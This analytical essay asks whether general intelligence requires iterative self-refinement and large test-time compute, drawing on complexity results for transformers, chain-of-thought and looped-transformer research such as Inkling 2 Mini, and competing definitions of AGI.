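# Does general intelligence require agents that refine their own work and large amounts of real-time compute?

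## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do, or learn to do, roughly the range of cognitive tasks that people can. Researchers disagree about what such a machine would need. One argument is that a system that answers in a single pass cannot be general, and that a general system would have to work in steps, check and revise its own output, and have a lot of computing power available while it works. This argument combines several claims, some mathematical and some about engineering, and any one of them could be false while the others are true.

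### How a language model produces an answer

Most of the systems in this dispute are built on the transformer, a neural network that reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. A transformer turns each input token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds some information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a small network transforms the result. One run through the stack is called a forward pass, and it produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software then picks a token, usually one with a high score. To get the next token, it adds the chosen token to the input and runs the stack again.

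A model with 100 layers puts every question through 100 stages per pass, whether the question is about the capital of France or a chess endgame. Each stage does a vast amount of arithmetic in parallel, but in one pass only about 100 steps can each build on the result of the one before.

A chain of thought gets around this by having the model write intermediate text and read it back before it answers. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The input is 2 + 2 × (5 − 1) + 3, and the transformer writes "= 2 + 2 × 4 + 3 = 2 + 8 + 3 = 10 + 3 = 13". Only the part after the last equals sign counts as the answer. Each rewriting is easy and starts from the one before. With 1,000 tokens of working, the 100-layer model has up to 100,000 stages in sequence.

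The term "single pass" can mislead, because a model runs a dozen or more passes to write one sentence. *S-AI-Recursive* (2026), which argues for iteration, objects that today's large language models all "reason in a single forward pass" and have no mechanism for reconsidering a provisional answer. This is true of one pass, but a model that writes out its working can read it and reconsider its answer in later passes. The objection fairly applies to a system that must commit to its answer at once, with no intermediate text.

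An agent extends the loop into the outside world. It is a model run repeatedly with tools, and each action depends on the results of earlier ones. A coding agent, for example, edits a file, runs the tests, reads the failure message and edits again. The formal agent that Qiao and colleagues define has a module that decides, a module that executes and a memory, all in a loop. In practice, an ordinary program called the harness runs that loop. It feeds the model its input, keeps its notes, runs its tools and decides when to stop. The choice of harness can greatly affect a model's score. Business Standard reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, under a harness that discards the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9% under one that keeps it.

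All of this takes compute, which engineers count in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A developer uses training compute once, to make the model. The model uses test-time compute, also called inference compute, each time it works on a user's task. *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, distinguishes three ways to use test-time compute: one long chain of thought, methods that grade or recombine pieces of chains, and many chains run in parallel with a vote at the end. Parallel chains multiply the arithmetic without lengthening the longest sequence of dependent steps, so using more compute doesn't necessarily mean taking more steps in sequence.

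### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the case runs like this:

1. General tasks include many that take a long series of steps, each of which needs the result of an earlier one.
2. One forward pass contains a fixed number of such steps.
3. So a general system must iterate, that is, run many passes and build on their results.
4. Iteration pays only if the system finds and repairs its errors along the way.
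5. Hard tasks need many iterations.
6. So a large amount of compute must be available during the task.

Premise 1 is the least disputed. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) divides cognition into ten faculties and holds that a system that lags behind people in any one of them lacks human generality. It also says that a system that cannot plan is likely to struggle with long, multi-step work. Premise 2 is true of the standard transformer but need not be true of a network with a different structure.

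Premise 4 supports the "refine their own work" half of the claim, but it is weaker than it looks. The usual argument for it is that errors compound. If each step is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result, then a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Correcting errors would help, but so would making fewer of them. At 99.99% accuracy per step, the same chain succeeds 99% of the time without any checking. Working in steps and revising those steps are separate abilities, and a system could need the first without needing much of the second. How much real models gain from revision has to be tested by experiment.

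There is also a gap between premises 5 and 6, because many iterations of a small model can take less arithmetic than a few passes through a huge one. Getting from "many" to "a large amount" requires figures for how many steps the tasks take and how big a network each step needs, and the argument includes neither.

### Three things "requires" can mean

The claim that general intelligence *requires* iteration may mean that no possible system could do without it. This is a claim of logical necessity, so a single possible counterexample refutes it, even one that nobody could build. For any finite set of questions of limited length, a table with every answer worked out in advance is such a counterexample. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) describes how storing results can save time but takes more space than a short program that loops. A child who has memorized the 100 entries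 of the single-digit multiplication table can recall a product without looping, but a table for pairs of ten-digit numbers would have nearly 10^20 entries.

The case for logical necessity is stronger when inputs can be any length. Qiao and colleagues prove that a single transformer of finite numerical precision cannot do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought, but that an agent with an external memory can. Such an agent can also carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. This result is stronger than the argument needs, because it also rules out some systems that iterate. But people can't do arithmetic of unlimited length either, and we still consider them generally intelligent. If AGI means being able to do the range of tasks humans can do, the theorem doesn't settle whether it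 requires such an agent.

A more modest and more interesting claim is that iteration is practically necessary, meaning that no system made with the networks, data and chips people can build will reach generality without it. To refute this, a real system would have to match people across the range of tasks without using intermediate text, second attempts or any tool the task doesn't call for. A hypothetical table with 10^20 entries wouldn't be enough. If larger training runs kept closing the gap between single-pass and step-by-step answers, on hard problems as well as easy ones, that would be weaker evidence against the claim, suggesting that the necessity is temporary.

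The remaining meaning is sufficiency, the claim that iteration plus enough compute would make current systems general. This is a different claim, though people easily confuse the two. ARC Prize described it in mid-2025 as the industry's new narrative and rejected it, saying "we still need new ideas". Its evidence was that no reasoning system it tested scored above 8.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. That evidence is much weaker now, given Astra's later results on the next version of the benchmark. A low score at one date was also the wrong kind of evidence to refute sufficiency. Better evidence would be a kind of task that people can do, but on which a system's score levels off however much test-time compute it gets and however it uses it. Later high scores don't prove sufficiency either, because the newer models also had new training.

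The claim that general intelligence requires large amounts of real-time compute can be read in the same three ways as the claim that it requires iteration, and the answers may differ. For example, iteration could be necessary in practice but need only modest compute.

### Which general intelligence?

The verdict also depends on how general intelligence is defined. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares three much-cited attempts to define AGI and concludes that they "are three quantities" rather than rival estimates of one. He then tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He finds that the claim is supported under a definition based on performance, but not under definitions based on psychometric tests or on acquiring new skills. Under an economic definition, the claim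 can't be judged without evidence that machines have replaced labour. He did the scoring alone, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are provisional, but it is hard to dispute that different definitions can lead to different verdicts on the same system.

OpenAI's Charter, which Euronews (2026) dates to 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard splits this into breadth and autonomy. Autonomy nearly makes iteration part of the definition, because some of the information a system needs doesn't exist until it has acted. It cannot read a customer's reply before it has written to the customer, or a test result before it has run the test, however deep its network is. The Charter doesn't specify whether the system must revise its own drafts or how much compute it may use. OpenAI's chief executive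 restated the company's aims in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which Euronews quotes on society's need to contend with "each successive level of AI capability". If generality comes in levels, each may require a different amount of compute.

A very different idea comes from Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. For him skill is only the output of intelligence, and what counts is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Schematically, each task contributes

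$$\text{expected value of}\quad \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the part of the solution that the system holds at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far the behaviour the test demands departs from what the system's starting state and the simplest solution to its practice examples already supply. The giant table of answers scores badly because it starts out able to do the task, so it overcomes almost no difficulty.

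Chollet's definition includes a loop in which the system responds, receives feedback and updates itself. The system learns from outside information in this loop, and could do so without ever rereading a draft. The formula doesn't include compute. Chollet lists three separate kinds of efficiency that could be added: the computation a finished skill uses, the computation used to produce it, and the time taken to produce it. Without them, a system that learned from three examples would score as highly intelligent even if it used a power station's entire output to do so. ARC Prize also emphasizes learning, defining AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans.

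*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures AI systems against a well-educated adult, using tests adapted from those psychologists give people. It covers ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. On-the-spot reasoning, where a chain of thought should help most, rose from 0 to 7 points out of 10. Long-term memory storage stayed at 0, and more steps per question would not obviously change that. An agent's harness that keeps notes might, but Hendrycks and colleagues call the similar practice of loading everything into a very long input a "capability contortion", a workaround that hides the weakness. On their view, part of what a harness contributes shouldn't count as the system's intelligence. It would count under OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI by the work a system can do.

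*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) defines AGI relative to a distribution of tasks and a stated resource budget. That seems the cleanest way to handle the compute half of the claim, because we can then ask what budget a system needs to pass, and on which tasks, rather than whether it needs a lot of compute.

### Two senses of "real-time"

"Real-time compute" can mean compute used during a task, or compute delivered soon enough to meet a deadline. A search for a mathematical proof may run for a week and use an enormous amount of compute with no significant deadline. A spoken reply may need little compute, but within a second or so. Compute used during a task is a total, measured in FLOPs. Meeting a deadline depends on the rate of computation and on how many steps must wait for one another, because extra chips cannot shorten a sequence in which each step needs the result of the last.

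If the six premises hold, they establish only that general intelligence requires large amounts of compute at run time. To show that it must also meet deadlines, we have to add that some of the tasks in the general range have them. Hendrycks and colleagues add this by including speed as one of their ten abilities. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 3 points out of 10 for speed, and the paper notes that GPT-5 often takes a long time in its "thinking" mode. The speed tests use simple tasks, such as choosing the larger of two numbers, so a system that took hours to prove a hard theorem would lose no points for speed as long as it did the simple tasks quickly.

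In office work, a better result doesn't always take longer. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while its predecessor took 75 minutes and scored 65.7%, according to Business Standard. Minutes are a poor measure of compute, though, because faster chips also save time.

### Four things behind "architecture or scale"

AI systems can vary in at least four ways: the structure of the network, the amount of training (parameters, data and compute), the training method, and the procedure at test time. People often blur these differences by describing the dispute as a choice between a new architecture and more scale.

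*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC benchmarks, shows how easily test-time compute can be confused with architecture. It attributes the jump from near-zero to near-human scores on ARC-AGI-1 to test-time compute, then takes the jump as support for the view that AGI needs "different architectures". But a developer can increase test-time compute without changing the network's structure. The reasoning models that ARC Prize tested produced long chains of thought because of a training method and a test-time procedure, neither of which requires a new kind of layer.

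Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 make a cleaner comparison, because only the harness changed while the network and its training stayed the same. Such comparisons are rare because a new model usually comes with more training, a different training method and a new harness, and it's impossible to tell from its score alone which change was responsible.

The distinction matters especially for premise 2. A developer can get past the fixed number of steps by changing the procedure, so that the model writes a chain of thought, or by changing the structure, as in a looped transformer, which sends its internal state through the same layers several times per token. More training can also make some of the steps unnecessary, because the model has already stored their results. Someone can therefore accept the whole argument for iteration without taking a side between architecture and scale.

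## Can a model answer every question without iterating?

A fixed number of steps per pass is a problem only if some tasks need more steps than the network has. Complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or hardware a problem takes, has precise results about this for transformers. Most concern inputs that grow without limit, which limits their relevance to general intelligence more than it first appears.

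### What a fixed stack of layers can compute

Theorists model a forward pass as a circuit, a set of simple gates wired together without loops, so signals travel through once from input to output. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path through it, which is also the number of steps that must happen one after another.

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays the same however long the input gets and their number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. The circuits use threshold gates, which count how many of their inputs are on and compare the count with a set number, so one gate can take a majority vote among a million inputs in a single step. TC0 therefore includes many problems that split into independent parts, such as multiplying and dividing long numbers.

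Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if the number of bits in each of its internal values grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. That is enough bits to point to any position in the input, but not to store a long input in one internal state. The proof holds for every setting of the weights, so better training can't get around the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the transformer's parallelism, which also makes training at massive scale practical. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers without a chain of thought inside TC0.

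The theorem covers a single pass. A model that reads its own output falls outside it, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out.

### Five cups and a thousand swaps

Suppose someone lines up five different cups, makes 1,000 swaps, each between any two cups, and asks for the final order. The obvious method is to follow the swaps one at a time, which takes 1,000 steps in sequence.

Helpers can make this faster. Two consecutive swaps combine into a single rearrangement, which you can work out without knowing where the cups stood beforehand. So 500 helpers can each combine one pair of swaps at the same time, 250 can then combine the results in pairs, and so on. The number of rearrangements left to combine falls from 1,000 to 500, 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, which takes 10 rounds, and doubling the number of swaps adds only one more. The total work is still about 1,000 steps, but the longest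 chain of dependent steps is 100 times shorter.

Ten rounds is not many, but the number grows with the number of swaps, and a TC0 circuit's depth can't grow. Nobody has found a method that needs only a fixed number of rounds, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. The pairing method puts the puzzle in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Barrington proved in 1986 that a very shallow circuit can turn any problem in NC1 into a five-cup puzzle. If TC0 circuits could solve the five-cup puzzle, they could therefore solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

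Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, use this theorem to show that no fixed-depth transformer can solve the puzzle at every length in one pass, assuming that TC0 differs from NC1. (In their version each move may rearrange all five cups, but any such move can be made from a few swaps.) Most complexity theorists believe the assumption, but nobody has proved it. Merrill and Sabharwal propose using transformers to test conjectures like this one. If a transformer learned such a problem and generalized perfectly to harder cases, that would be a hint that the conjecture is false.

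Li and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't depend on a conjecture. They keep the number of bits constant, as real chips do, and round after every addition. This puts the transformer in AC0, a weaker class whose circuits have no gates that count. Mathematicians have proved that AC0 circuits can't solve the cup puzzle, or even tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of 1s. But Li and colleagues' proof assumes that the network adds numbers one after another in a fixed order. Parallel chips often add in a branching order, a case these researchers leave for later work. So I wouldn't rely too heavily on this version when thinking about deployed models.

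### What written steps add

A chain of thought removes the limit on depth. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can compute anything a circuit with T gates can. In their construction, each token records the output of one gate, and the next pass looks up the two earlier outputs it needs to compute the next gate. To track the cups, the model writes their order after each swap, which takes about 1,000 steps.

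*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that, for a slightly idealized transformer, how much a model gains from intermediate steps depends on how the number of steps grows with the input's length. The step counts below are for a 1,000-token input and leave out constant factors.

| Steps allowed for n input tokens | At n = 1,000 | What the model can solve |
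|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | Also every problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve in one reading, such as the cups |
| Proportional to n² | About 1,000,000 | Also whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of n | Depends on the power | Exactly the class P, the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of n |

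The logarithmic chain of thought in the second row adds nothing that a wider single pass couldn't do, because a short chain has few possible versions. Ten yes-or-no tokens allow 1,024 sequences, and a wide circuit can try them all at once and keep the one that is consistent. The 10 rounds that were enough for the cups are not equivalent to 10 tokens, because the first round alone produces 500 results and a token records only one symbol.

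Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers on the five-cup problem. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5, but even shallow networks solved the problem with one. A chain of thought also gives the model more information during training, which might have explained the difference, so Li and colleagues trained other networks to predict all the intermediate results without reading them back. These networks did much worse, which showed that the improvement came from using one result to compute the next.

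These findings seem to conflict with the theorem of Qiao and colleagues that a chain of thought isn't enough for arithmetic on expressions of every length, but the findings rest on assumptions that the theorem doesn't include. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision grow slowly with the length of the text, and Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length.

### Problems with no known shortcut

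The cups are easy to parallelize because any number of swaps has the same effect as one of 120 rearrangements. Many processes have no such compact summary. Rule 110, for example, is a row of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, eight fixed rules determine each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. A row of 1,000 cells has 2^1000 possible states, so a table summarizing the effect of many ticks on the whole row would be impossibly large.

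*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls a problem inherently serial if no circuit of feasible size can solve it in a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's length. By this definition, the cup puzzle is parallel. Predicting Rule 110 is inherently serial if any problem in P is, which is another widely held but unproven assumption. This is because Rule 110 can imitate any computer program, so a general shortcut for predicting it would be a shortcut for every program. The paper hypothesizes that reasoning, decision making and modelling physical systems include many inherently serial problems, and that progress on them requires more serial computation because extra parallel hardware can't replace it.

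A wider network can make up for some missing depth by storing more, but the storage needed soon becomes impractical. After 10 ticks, a cell in Rule 110 depends on only 21 starting cells, so a table with 2^21 entries, about 2 million, is enough to jump 10 ticks ahead. A network with 100 layers, each doing one such jump, could reach tick 1,000. To reach tick 10,000 the same way, each layer would have to jump 100 ticks, and the table would need 2^201 entries, or about 10^60.

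Repetition doesn't always add serial depth, so counting a system's passes isn't enough to establish how much serial computation it performs. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start from noise and clean it up over many passes. Liu and colleagues prove that if each pass stays within TC0 and the output has a fixed size, the whole procedure also stays within TC0, even with infinitely many passes. The later passes only bring the output closer to a target that a fixed number of passes can already approximate. The proof assumes that the network has learned its denoising task well.

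The hypothesis is weakest in moving from these mathematical problems to the tasks people care about. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern the worst case, and that a parallel method might handle most practical cases or give a good enough approximation. For example, an engineer can predict the pressure of a gas without following a single molecule. They argue that solving a mathematics question resembles evaluating a circuit of arithmetic operations, which is inherently serial in general. But a typical school problem has only a handful of operations, so the resemblance is weak evidence that a deep network needs to iterate to solve it. They also cite experiments in which one long chain of thought beats a vote among shorter ones, but serial steps can help without being necessary.

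### Long inputs, deep networks and learning

A theorem about every possible length leaves open what happens at the lengths people actually use. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, show how far ordinary depth goes. For n swaps, a transformer can carry out the pairing method with

$$4\lceil \log_2 n\rceil + 5$$

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,000 swaps that is 45 layers. Their bound for a fixed depth gives about 220,000 swaps for 80 layers, the depth of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and about 7 million for the 100-layer model in the earlier examples. So the most famous problem that a transformer supposedly can't solve in one pass is one that a large transformer could solve in one pass at any length a person would ever ask about.

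The same trick can require a lot of working space. To find out whether a route connects two points in a network of 1,000 points, the construction needs only 38 layers, but it also needs a billion blank tokens (n³ for n points). Depth that grows logarithmically also doesn't help with inherently serial problems, such as evaluating a circuit, unless the standard assumption about them is false.

The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training would ever find them. In the construction by Li and colleagues, the numbers that tell the network each token's position also contain the wiring of the circuit, so the theorist has in effect written the program into the network. There is no obvious reason why training on ordinary text would produce anything like it.

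Merrill and Sabharwal found that training does work, at least for the cups. They trained networks with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects, and recorded the longest sequence on which the best network of each depth was at least 95% accurate. The layers required grew by about 4.8 each time the length doubled, close to the 4 in the formula. By their fitted line, 24 layers are enough for about 310 moves. Doubling the width of a six-layer network, by contrast, added only about seven moves. However, these networks were trained only on this task, with the correct answer provided after every move. A language model has to learn such skills from text that seldom includes the intermediate states, so it may fail at lengths that its depth would allow.

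### A machine that only looks things up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Block described a counterpart to the table of answers worked out in advance, a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. The machine stores every conversation that it and a judge could type in an hour in which its side sounds like a sensible person. Whenever the judge types something, it finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and replies with the next line. A circuit with enough gates could compare the conversation with every entry at once, so each reply would take only a few steps in sequence. Without working anything out, the machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation.

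Block argued that the machine is *not* intelligent, and hence that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees that it isn't intelligent but argues that its linguistic behaviour is enough to show this. On either view, the machine doesn't show that intelligence is possible without iteration. It shows this only if general intelligence means being able to do the tasks, as in OpenAI's Charter. Even someone who accepts Block's conclusion would need a further argument that iteration is what the machine lacks.

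The usual reply is that the table is too big. Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), accepts that the table is finite, since people exchange only a finite amount of information before judging each other conscious. He concludes that computability theory can't rule out a machine that passes the Turing test. But the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation and would not fit in the observed universe. He cites an upper limit of roughly 10^122 bits for any observable process. A table of every possible exchange of 51 characters, at eight bits each, would already have more entries than that. Shieber's *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) also rejects the example, arguing that no memorizing machine could pass the test.

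I find the reply convincing against the giant table, but it doesn't show that a feasible system has to iterate. Many networks fall between the table and a program that loops, storing some results and computing others, and one of them might be both shallow and small enough to build. Aaronson similarly argues that there is no compelling evidence that any program able to pass the Turing test must be about as wasteful as the table, and that even if this were true, mathematicians would have little hope of proving it with current methods.

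### Which sense of "requires" survives

If general intelligence means being able to do the range of tasks that people can do, iteration is not logically necessary, because a lookup table could in principle cover those tasks. Even for inputs of any length, the case against fixed-depth transformers depends mostly on unproven assumptions.

The claim that iteration is necessary in practice is stronger. On an inherently serial problem, a network of fixed depth and practical width will fail once the problem is long enough, whereas a model using a chain of thought can take more steps. If people's work includes long problems of this kind, and approximations aren't good enough, any general system that can be built has to iterate. The theorems don't establish how long the problems in people's work are, so this claim is empirical, but it is plausible. Someone tracing a fault through a large program,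 for example, may have to follow hundreds of steps that each depend on the last.

There is only a little support for the claim that iteration is sufficient. With enough steps, a transformer with the right weights can solve any given problem in P, but training may not find those weights, and the number of steps can be very large. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is probably intractable in practice. Problems like the cups, though, need only a modest number of steps, proportional to the length of the input.

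The constructions above support working in steps but not self-refinement, because the model writes each step correctly the first time and never checks or revises it. The steps don't have to appear as text, either. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can match any deterministic chain-of-thought computation in the same number of iterations.

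## Can the iteration happen inside the network?

A model that writes a chain of thought takes extra steps by generating more tokens. A looped transformer instead sends its internal state through some of its layers more than once before it writes the next token. If this works well enough, a system could iterate without writing out intermediate steps or acting on the outside world, which would weaken the case for an agent-like loop around the network.

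### Several rounds per token

In a common design, the opening layers turn the input into internal states, one list of numbers per token. The middle layers then transform these states over several rounds, with each round's output becoming the input to the same layers in the next. After the last round, the closing layers produce the scores for the next token, as in any transformer.

The middle layers have the same weights in every round, but they produce a different result because each round starts from a different state. Similarly, a calculator's square-root key performs the same operation every time, but pressing it three times on 256 gives 16, then 4, then 2.

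Writing and rereading text passes on much less information than passing the internal state directly. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a state of 4,000 numbers at 8 bits each can hold 32,000 bits. Later passes in an ordinary transformer can also use the internal states of earlier tokens, but each layer can use only states from the layers below it, so a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only as a token.

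A loop also updates every token of the input at once. With the right weights, it could solve the cup puzzle in about 10 rounds by combining the swaps in pairs, while a chain of thought needs about 1,000 tokens.

Reasoning in text has advantages too. The text stays in the input, so a model writing line 300 of its working can still look up line 3, whereas each round of a loop replaces the state from the round before. A chain of thought can also be as long as the problem requires, up to the model's input limit, while many loops stop after a set number of rounds.

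### Inkling 2 Mini

Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, released a looped transformer called Inkling 2 Mini in November 2026. It has 24 layers in four blocks of six. *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026) explains that the first and last blocks run once per token and the two middle blocks run three times. Each token therefore passes through 6 + 3 × 12 + 6 = 48 layers, which matches the figure in Rogge's *Hill-climbing Inkling 2 Mini inference on one RTX PRO 6000* (2026).

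Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning its layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the model has 26.4 billion parameters but uses 3.4 billion per token, or 5.4 billion when counting a parameter each time it is used.

Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) compares Inkling 2 Mini with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba that uses all its parameters for every token. The Intelligence Index in the first row combines several benchmarks.

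| | Inkling 2 Mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 20 | 20 |
| Parameters used per token | 5.4 billion, counting repeats | 27 billion |
| Output tokens per task | About 152,000 | About 110,000 |
| Cost per task | $0.59 | $3.53 |
| Time per task | 9.0 minutes | 38.2 minutes |

Artificial Analysis estimates that Inkling used about 2.8 times less compute. (Multiplying parameters by output tokens in the table gives about 3.6 times less, so the estimate may also count input tokens.)

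The saving doesn't come from the loop, so this result is weaker evidence for looping than it looks. A mixture-of-experts model already does little arithmetic per token, and Inkling's loop increases the amount. The two models also differ in other ways. Different companies trained them, and IT之家's *TML 发布循环 Transformer 模型 Inkling 2 Mini，多项表现在 100B 以内领先* reports that Thinking Machines kept only the 128 most-used of the original 384 experts in each layer. Inkling also isn't the cheapest way to reach this level, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 28 at $0.15 per task.

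A better test of looping is to change only the number of rounds. Thinking Machines did this with a research version of the model whose number of rounds can vary. The company measured how long a task the model could do without a chain of thought, where a task's length is the time it takes a person. The model could do 16-second tasks with one round and 37-second tasks with three. On a benchmark of serial reasoning, performance kept improving up to ten rounds, twice as many as the model had in training. These are the company's own measurements, and 37 seconds of human work is still very little, but the results suggest that the rounds themselves help.

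The company also says looping lets the model reach the right answer with fewer tokens. That is plausible compared with the same model running fewer rounds, because the research version's chain of thought got shorter as the rounds increased. It isn't true compared with Qwen, which used fewer tokens than Inkling for the same score.

Looping did not improve factual knowledge. Inkling's score on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual accuracy, is in line with other models of its size. In the research version, extra rounds improved results on tests that involve working through a very long input, but not on four tests of knowledge. Extra rounds can't add facts that aren't already in the weights. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) describes the loop as a trick that makes the model work as if it had more parameters, which may be fair for reasoning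 but not for factual knowledge.

The loop also accounts for only a small part of Inkling's iteration. It doubles the number of layers each token passes through, from 24 to 48, but the model writes about 152,000 tokens per task, for up to 7.3 million sequential stages. Qwen3.8-27B has 64 layers, according to Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models*, so its 110,000 tokens give up to 7.0 million. The two models reach the same score with almost the same number of stages. That could easily be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that rounds inside the network and tokens outside it are partly interchangeable.

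### Unrolling the loop

Suppose someone unrolls Inkling's loop, which means making two extra copies of its 12 middle layers and stacking all the layers in the order the loop runs them. The new network has 48 layers and no loop, and it computes exactly the same outputs.

It works for any fixed number of rounds. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* describes a model that loops its whole stack of layers t times. Step by step, it computes

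$$h_0 = E(\text{tokens}), \qquad h_k = S(h_{k-1}) \ \text{ for } k = 1, \dots, t, \qquad \text{scores} = D(h_t)$$

Here E turns tokens into internal states, S is one pass through the whole stack, h_k is the state after k rounds, and D turns the final state into scores for the next token. The equations are the same whether the computer stores S once or t times.

Looping therefore saves parameters but not arithmetic. Inkling's weights take up about 20 GB, which fits on a good laptop. The unrolled version would need roughly twice that if the layers are similar in size, and would do the same number of additions and multiplications per token. Looping doesn't necessarily reduce the work of fetching weights from memory either. In estimating the model's speed, Thinking Machines counts a fresh read of the looped weights in every round.

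The equivalence holds in only one direction. An ordinary 48-layer network can have different weights in every layer, so a looped 24-layer network generally can't reproduce it. The extra weights also let the ordinary network store more facts. But sharing weights may make it easier to learn a procedure that repeats the same step, because the network has to learn the step only once.

A loop with a fixed number of rounds is still subject to the limits on fixed-depth networks, though adding layers can let a network handle much longer inputs. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula for the cup puzzle, 24 layers are enough for 16 swaps and 48 are enough for 1,024. A loop escapes the limits only if its number of rounds can grow with the length of the input, because then no single stack of layers is equivalent to it at every length.

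Unrolling is a problem for the third premise of the original argument, that a general system must iterate. Inkling iterates within each token and its unrolled copy doesn't, yet they take the same steps in the same order and produce the same answers. If one were generally intelligent, it would be odd to deny that the other was. The premise is easier to defend as the claim that a general system needs enough sequential steps, whether they come from a loop, more layers or a chain of thought.

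### Training a network to use its loop

Extra rounds are useful only if the layers can use their own output. Jonas Geiping and others built a model called Huginn in 2025 to do this. During training, the software repeated the central block a random number of times, from 1 to 64, with low numbers more common, so the weights had to work for many different numbers of rounds. According to The Decoder's *Huginn*, the model beat several open models with twice as many parameters and more training data on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8k and MATH. Its absolute performance was not groundbreaking.

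*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* trains for this more directly. The model predicts the next token after every round, and the training procedure scores each prediction. The model also learns how many rounds to use.

Adding a loop to a finished model would take much less computation than training a looped model. Chen and colleagues tried this in *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026), running a few middle layers of existing models more than once without retraining. Digisensus quotes their gains on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, as 2.6 percentage points for a model with 4 billion parameters and at most 1.1 points for one with 30 billion.

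In October 2026, Digisensus tested the same method on Qwen3.8-27B and on a mixture-of-experts model with 125 billion parameters. If x is the internal state, g the chosen group of layers and K the number of rounds, each round computes

$$x \leftarrow x + \frac{1}{K}\,\bigl(g(x) - x\bigr)$$

so the state moves only part of the way towards what the layers would normally produce. Without this damping, repetition tends to push the state outside the range that the later layers can handle.

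Digisensus tried dozens of settings on the 27-billion-parameter model and 34 on the larger one, and none improved accuracy by more than chance would explain. Some settings made the models much less accurate. For example, looping the first four layers of the smaller model cut its accuracy on a sample of questions from 60.85% to 11%.

Looping made the larger model more likely to begin its reply with an answer letter, but hardly any better at choosing the right one. At one point this looked like improvement because the probability of the correct letter rose, but the probability of the wrong letters rose too.

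This was a small test by one company, and MMLU-Pro may be poorly suited to showing a benefit because it largely tests knowledge, which extra rounds didn't improve in Thinking Machines' model either. Digisensus also tried its two best settings on 198 graduate-level science questions and found no significant change, but a test that small could easily miss a gain of a few points. The result is evidence against the idea that simply adding a loop to a finished model improves it, but we can infer little from it about networks trained with a loop from the start.

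### Where a tiny model's gains came from

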